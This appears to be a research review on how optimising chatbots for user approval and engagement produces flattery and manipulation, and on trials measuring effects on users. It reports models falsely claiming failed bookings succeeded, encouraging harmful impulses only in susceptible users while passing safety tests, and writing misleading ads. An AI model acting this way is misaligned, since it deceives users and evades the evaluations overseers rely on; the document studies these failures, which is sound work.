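Suppose the original model gave the two replies equally often. With κ at 1, the trained model gives the flattering reply 65% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With κ at 0.1, the odds in favor of the flattering reply become about 490 to 1, and the 35% who wanted a blunt answer almost never get one. Training rarely reaches this ideal solution, but it moves in that direction.

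Shirali (2025) points out in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that this way of training language models assumes people's preferences are consistent. If people always approved of what was good for them, a model that maximised approval would serve their interests. Premise 2 describes people whose preferences are inconsistent.

### Choosing between finished models

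Developers also use people's reactions to decide which model to release. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new ChatGPT model with a small number of users before release. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

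One such test settles only one decision, so it shapes a model much less than training on millions of ratings does. But a company that repeats the test for every update will keep the versions people react well to, perhaps without knowing which feature made the difference.

Patterns of use can cover a longer period than a rating does. Someone who gets bad advice may give it a thumbs-up today and stop using the product next month. A return visit is therefore some evidence that the last visit was worthwhile, though people also return out of habit. To know how far to trust these measures, developers need some account of how a person's behaviour can fail to reflect their interests.

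### Why a longer visit can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest wants more and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right. The researchers then model an online platform in the host's position. Its sole goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

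In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item the reflective self wants is worth *v*, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but with probability *p* the impulsive self goes on to the next item anyway, and the same can happen after that one. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the content's "moreishness".

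The wanted part of the visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. If *p* is zero, the visit ends after those five items, with a value of 5. If *p* is 0.5, the user sees one more item than they wanted, so the visit is longer but its value falls to 4. If *p* is 0.8, they see four unwanted items, for a total of nine and a value of 1.

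Better content could also have led the user to consume nine items. If *p* stayed at zero and *q* rose to 8/9, the user would want all nine and gain 9 units. A platform that recorded only the length of visits couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because a livelier video may be both more useful and harder to stop watching. The table's last column assumes that each wanted item's value rises with moreishness, from 2 to 2 + 0.8*p*.

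| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Value if the items are otherwise unchanged | Value if the items also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

If the items don't improve, the user gains nothing from a visit once *p* reaches 5/6, or about 0.83. Above that point, the user expects to lose by visiting and stays away. As *p* rises, use would therefore increase steadily and then suddenly stop. If the items do improve, some moreishness helps, and the user does best when *p* is 0.5. But visits keep getting longer until *p* is almost 0.9, when they last nearly 14 items and again give the user no net benefit. In both cases, the longest visits leave the user no better off than not visiting at all.

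In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to stay. Return visits are therefore a better guide to value than time spent, provided users predict their own behaviour accurately. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people underestimated their use, and past use drew them back to the apps. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this kind of habit out of their model. Where habit is strong, return visits, like time spent, may lead a company to overestimate how much users value its product.

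### How far ahead a user must plan

A user who understood this could try to teach the algorithm what they really want. Shirali works out when that would be worth the effort. In his model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and learns about the user from what they accept and refuse. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming manner keeps people talking but delays their progress.

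Suppose an affirming session is worth 8 units to the user and a more challenging one is worth 10, but the affirming one lasts longer. The algorithm offers the affirming session by default because enough other users prefer it. The user can signal a different taste only by refusing, which means giving up 8 units. Let γ be the weight the user gives to each session relative to the one before. Accepting every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once, and getting the better session from then on, is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.8.

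Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

*r(b)* / (*r(b)* − *r(a)*),

where *r(a)* is the value of the tempting option and *r(b)* that of the better one. Here the user must look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 sessions ahead. If the affirming session were worth 9.5, they would have to look more than 20 ahead. Users with shorter horizons accept what the algorithm offers, and it goes on offering it. The model thus predicts that small losses will be the hardest to correct, even though they can add up over many sessions.

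A button for expressing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort. If it took 1 unit of effort, and affirming sessions lasted twice as long as challenging ones, the required horizon in this example would fall from 5 sessions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so this is probably harder for real users. A thumbs-down button could work the same way, but only if people used it to express their considered view instead of their first reaction.

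### Stimuli that attract without satisfying

A user can also fail to notice that a product isn't meeting their needs. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) simulated this on a grid of squares. A simple agent searches for squares that satisfy five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. It deals with its most basic unmet need first. Every need gradually returns, so the agent has to keep going back to squares that satisfy it.

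Each square has an appeal, which determines how strongly it attracts the agent, and a rate at which it satisfies the need. In the "supportive" version of the grid, more appealing squares also satisfy the need faster, so the agent can safely follow its attractions. In the "adversarial" version, Lehman adds belonging squares that are very appealing but satisfy the need slowly. These squares are superstimuli, like an endless feed that attracts a lonely person without giving them much company.

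The agent spent longer on these squares and met fewer of its needs overall. Its more basic needs returned while it was trying to meet its need for belonging, and it had to deal with them before it could move on to esteem or self-actualisation. The less satisfying Lehman made the added squares, the worse the agent did. An observer who inferred the agent's needs from its choices would have concluded that it wanted more of the added squares.

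Lehman next started from the supportive grid and let an optimisation process redesign the belonging squares to maximise engagement. At first, the agent's engagement and satisfaction rose together because it spent less time wandering. Then the process began to produce appealing but unsatisfying squares, which held the agent longer, and satisfaction fell while engagement continued to rise. When Lehman optimised for satisfaction instead, engagement also rose as a by-product.

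The outcome follows from the simulation's rules, under which the agent never learns that an appealing square is a poor one. People sometimes do learn that an appealing product is a poor one. The simulation can't show how often real products behave this way, but it shows why early success shouldn't reassure a company much. Engagement and satisfaction could improve together for some time, and the company could reasonably conclude that they always would.

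*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap on social media. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so an algorithm can predict them more easily. The paper offers no new data on this. Chatbots also receive a written request explaining what the user wants, which a video feed usually lacks.

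### Training a chatbot for retention

Chai Research, a company whose app lets people talk to invented friends, mentors and characters, made engagement an explicit target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) argues that the most important quality in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Paying people to compare replies was slow and expensive, so the company's researchers instead used what ordinary users did after receiving a reply.

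The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, whether the user would ask for a different reply, or both. For each user message, the chatbot produced four possible replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. They did not retrain the chatbot. They then assigned new users to different versions of the system for thirty days.

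| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to a version with no reward model. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise means 13 would be. In other tests, with more data and different settings, the researchers lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

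The reward model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. This roughly fits Kleinberg's model if some of the extra conversation was unwanted, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. Choosing replies that people didn't want to replace brought more of them back, which suggests competition for loyal users doesn't reward every trick that prolongs a chat.

But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the users who stayed were better off. The users' ratings are little help in judging this, since 84% were the maximum four stars. The experiment shows that a company can steer a chatbot towards retention cheaply, using a small language model from 2021 and no paid raters.

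### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at a large company involved many signals at once. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

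OpenAI later explained that it normally trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

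A small example shows how a change of weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal puts the blunt reply 1 point ahead of the flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.62 points ahead. If the two signals count equally, the blunt reply leads by 0.38 points. With κ at 0.1, and a model that originally gave both replies equally often, the odds are about 45 to 1 in favour of the blunt reply. If users' ratings stay the same but count 2.2 times as much as the main signal, the flattering reply leads by 0.36 points, and the odds are almost 40 to 1 in its favour.

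OpenAI also had a chance to stop the update before release. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results. It released the model because of the users' positive reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

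*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by Khaleej Times, reports that one version under test was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. In Kleinberg's model, return visits are a better signal than time spent, but here they also favoured the flattering version, at least at first.

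The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. OpenAI's own account is narrower, listing patterns of use among the results of A/B tests but not among the reward signals in training. In both accounts, users' immediate reactions influenced which model the public received, but the accounts differ on how deliberately the company pursued engagement.

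The case supports premise 4, with some qualifications. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company made several changes at once, so we can't tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the ratings. It also reversed the update within days, after feedback from many of the same users whose reactions had helped produce it. People can like individual answers and still object to the product when they notice the pattern.

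Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, which it estimated at about 100,000 people, were still using the model every day when OpenAI announced plans to retire it in February 2026. Many protested that its replacement was cold, and a company that listened only to its most devoted users would have kept GPT-4o.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

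In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether user feedback alone can make a model manipulative, using simulated users to control other influences. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

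The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some wanted a therapist's support for a harmful impulse, such as taking drugs again. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket, which the model had to do with a tool that always failed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged the impulses and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

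Not every user would reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of simulated users. Even when only 2% of them gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving suitable advice to the other 98%. Clues in users' backgrounds were enough for the model to tell the groups apart, so it could please both instead of losing the majority's approval by encouraging everyone.

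Such a model is hard to detect. An A/B test that averaged over all users would mostly reflect the 98% who got good advice. Williams and colleagues also gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored no differently from the original, because the tests didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by adding conventional safety data. This improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training material. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it replaced one kind of deception with another. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but more often steered people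 away from booking.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying to the therapy users. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this doesn't prove that the model planned to manipulate anyone. But a developer who read the reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily have found it reassuring.

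No real person took part in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the four situations was unrealistic. Real users might reward bad advice less consistently, which would make the pattern harder to learn. The findings also apply less to paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't adjust to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as being unable to check whether a booking went through.

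### Competing for an audience

Sometimes the reactions that shape a model come from the people its users are writing for, such as a shop's customers or a politician's voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over such audiences. The title alludes to an essay about how competition drives people to sacrifice things they value.

The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three tasks: advertising products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two messages based on the same facts, and a language model simulating 20 different people chose between them. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message that most of this audience preferred. In one version, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

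The table gives the results of that version. The win rate is how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another language model checked the messages for misleading claims about products in one task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
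|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

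These results are less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The 188.6% increase it reports in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama produced less disinformation on social media after training and still won more often. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. Qwen's sales messages became more misleading with almost no gain in popularity, so some of the deception may be a side effect of training rather than necessary for winning.

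El and Zou checked one result with real people, who compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. The simulated audience's taste was therefore reasonably realistic, at least for advertising. The participants couldn't check the descriptions they chose, just as a chatbot user can like an answer without yet knowing whether it is true.

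This evidence supports a broader version of premise 4 than the argument requires. Training on immediate reactions can favour falsehood as well as gratification, because a claim only has to seem good when the user chooses it.

### What else shapes a model

Neither experiment with simulated people reproduces how large companies train their main products. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes using example answers for the model to imitate, several reward signals, expert testers and safety tests. A model can learn from users' ratings without becoming a flatterer if flattering answers lose enough points for inaccuracy. The premise is therefore strongest for a product like Chai's, where the company chose engagement as the goal, and weaker where developers use ratings as one signal among many.

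OpenAI also guides training and evaluation with written principles in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. Written principles affect a model only if training rewards following them, and they affect the decision to release it only if someone checks whether the model follows them.

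After the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In March 2026 it published tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe them in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Tests like these make obvious flattery less likely to reach the public. But the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that the tests could still miss a model that behaves badly only with a few susceptible people, unless they include similar people.

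The company has also changed what it says about engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness and had changed how it used feedback, but it gave no details of that change. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Users' reported preference for HH is a reason to doubt that inference.

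In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment in the Model Spec to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out the goal that Hibbard's imaginary executive gave his server. OpenAI can still pursue time on site that benefits people, so somebody has to decide which time does. If the company judges that by ratings and return visits, it will rely on the same signals that misled it in April 2025.

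## What AI systems that people prefer do to them over time

Ratings and return visits would be safe to train on if the answers people liked were also good for them later. To test this, researchers need to randomly assign people to receive different kinds of answers and follow up with them afterwards. Random assignment matters because people choose how they use chatbots, and someone who talks to one every night may have been lonely before they started. Several groups have run such trials since 2025. The largest lasted about a month or less and mostly compared one kind of AI conversation with another, so they are better evidence about which chatbots are harmful than about whether people would be better off without chatbots.

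### Flattery and other people

The best-documented harm comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, and asked another 804 to imagine themselves in somebody else's. The imagined quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum's readers had decided that the person asking did. Participants in this experiment read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to make amends than those who read the other reply. In the real quarrels, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People in both experiments rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher.

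Participants were randomly assigned to the answers they saw, so the answers caused these differences. The version of the paper published in *Science* in March 2026 includes three experiments with more than 2,400 people, according to The Next Web (2026). Ordinary chatbots flatter people about as much as the one in the real-quarrel experiment did. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 forum cases in which readers had blamed the person asking. On average, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

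The comparison answers in these experiments were critical, however, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which set out several points of view without taking sides. It reports results from 1,364 American adults who were randomly given a flattering chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

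Over the three weeks, people who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with human company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. This is a small difference, 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if flattery had no effect. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

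Satisfaction was not among the four main outcomes the researchers planned to test, so this result needs to be replicated. Flattery clearly affected only one of those four. People usually preferred friends and family to the chatbot as a source of personal advice, and flattery reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It had no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

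Ibrahim and colleagues think that the flattering chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them 0.56 points better than the chatbot did, but among those who used the flattering one, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how well understood people felt. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they also found no sign that flattery about a quarrel makes people think worse of the other person.

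In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who followed this preference would therefore release the chatbot that slightly lowered satisfaction with human company. The two experiments had different participants, so we don't know whether the people who would choose flattery are also the ones it affects most.

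The three-week trial may exaggerate the effect of ordinary use, because the researchers picked topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The trial may also understate the effect, because its chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, while many commercial chatbots now store information about their users.

### Advice that people follow

Advice from AI could still be good for people even if it makes other company a little less satisfying. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people from a representative British sample, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said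 they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice could have serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, a slight difference. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may simply have been readier to make changes in their lives.

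Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether advice was better than no conversation at all. But talking about a problem had no lasting advantage over talking about a hobby. One conversation is also a weak treatment, and some advice, such as to look for a new job, might take longer than three weeks to help.

The trial also found little sign of harm. By the follow-up, 6% to 8% of people in each group had gone from below to above a clinical screening threshold for depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same whatever they had discussed, so someone can get worse after talking to a chatbot without the conversation being the cause. The researchers had filtered out harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and they did not recruit people in crisis.

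People may also overstate how much advice changes what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice* describes an experiment with about 570 participants, some of whom were advisers.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with either an AI system or another person. They liked the AI's advice better, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when real money was at stake.

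### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

Serious harms may be too rare to appear in a trial of a few thousand people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI classifier rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to distort the user's beliefs, to replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or to lead them to act against their own values.

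Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

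The false beliefs usually began as a user's own suspicion, such as that relatives were spying on them, which Claude then confirmed. In other conversations, users asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. Some later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

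This pattern suggests that ratings reflect harm only when the user has noticed it, though the study's method of identifying harm exaggerates the contrast. The classifier sees only the conversation, so it relies partly on remarks like "you've opened my eyes" to identify an adopted belief, and on complaints to identify a regretted action. The first group will therefore include many pleased users, and the second many displeased ones.

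The ratings also don't show that people prefer to be misled. Users weren't randomly assigned to these conversations, and someone in distress might give a thumbs-up because they felt less alone. When the researchers used a reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such answers became neither much more nor much less common. The reward model's training to be helpful, honest and harmless may have offset the bias in users' ratings, but it did not eliminate disempowering answers.

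### Growing attached while liking a chatbot less

A single rating can also mislead because people's feelings about a chatbot change with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned one to each participant. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life.

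The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers measured | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
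| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A developer who compared the two after one conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm version a month later. People also became sadder about conversations ending, by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly more with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, which neuroscientists have also found with some rewards.

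Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people are also sad to leave friends who are good for them. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers reply that people in a good friendship come to feel better understood, whereas participants felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the warm versions. The warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

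For 23% of participants, attachment rose while liking fell. Chance alone could produce about that share, because attachment and liking can each rise or fall, which makes four combinations. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, and this increased to one more in every 11 when the warm version also came with emotional topics instead of political ones.

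People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate version. Developers who adjust warmth to suit users' first impressions would therefore tend, without meaning to, to choose the level that creates the most attachment.

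The topic of conversation had a small effect on health. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who had discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that this difference arose because discussing politics helped, not because discussing emotional matters hurt. But the researchers recruited the single-conversation group for a separate study, so this comparison was not randomised.

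### Companionship and loneliness

The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting social benefit from a warm chatbot, but *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that people felt less lonely after a 15-minute chat with an AI companion than before it. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person and larger than after watching videos. Loneliness also fell in a study in which people chatted with a companion daily for a week.

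Both results can be true, because a conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without reducing it a month later. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested the longer-term effect in a two-week experiment with new university students, published in 2026. Students who exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who kept a short journal.

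*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Because the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the time of year.

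Differences between the randomised groups were small. Personal conversations left people about 0.03 points lonelier on a 1-to-4 scale than free conversation did, but also a little less dependent on the chatbot. People who used voice mode were slightly less lonely than those who used text. These estimates are less reliable than a simple comparison between groups because they adjust for how long people talked, which the voice modes had increased.

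In the trial's most quoted result, heavy users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than light users, even after adjusting for how they started. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is an association. Someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

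In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI who had chosen the app for themselves, 237 of whom also shared their chats. About 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using it, and their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than other users'. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or confided in it most. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

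Stanford HAI announced the paper's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 under the title *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), but a survey taken at one time can't show that anything got worse. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, and people with fewer friends also tend to be less happy. Stanford (2026) notes that confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, and the researchers suspect that confiding in a chatbot differs because it can't share anything of its own life in return. Another possible explanation is that people in distress have more to confide.

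Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and those who did tended to become lonelier. This is better evidence of harm than a one-time survey, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

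*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the Reddit posts of people who started using companion chatbots with those of similar people who didn't. After they started, users wrote more about their relationships and emotions, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study matched people on their earlier posts, but this can't account for a crisis that led someone to download the app and never appeared in those posts.

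### Skills

People also like AI systems that save them effort, but they would have learned something from some of that effort. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, using a software library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz immediately afterwards, that half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without the assistant. The group with the assistant had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

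The programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well on the quiz, while those who had it write everything tended to score badly. They chose their own approach, though, so more motivated learners may have asked for more explanations. The quiz also came too soon to show whether the low scorers would have caught up with practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance while it was available. Once the researchers took it away, people who had used it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. About ten minutes of use was enough to produce these effects. The experiments don't show how long they last.

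The design of the AI system can prevent some of this harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but in a later unaided exam its users scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who used the hint-giving version did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

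There is less evidence about experienced professionals. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

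Losing a skill does not always harm a person's long-term interests. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have satellite navigation. The loss matters more when someone needs the skill to check the AI system's work, as a programmer or a doctor does, or when learning was the purpose of the task.

### Whether heavy use is an addiction

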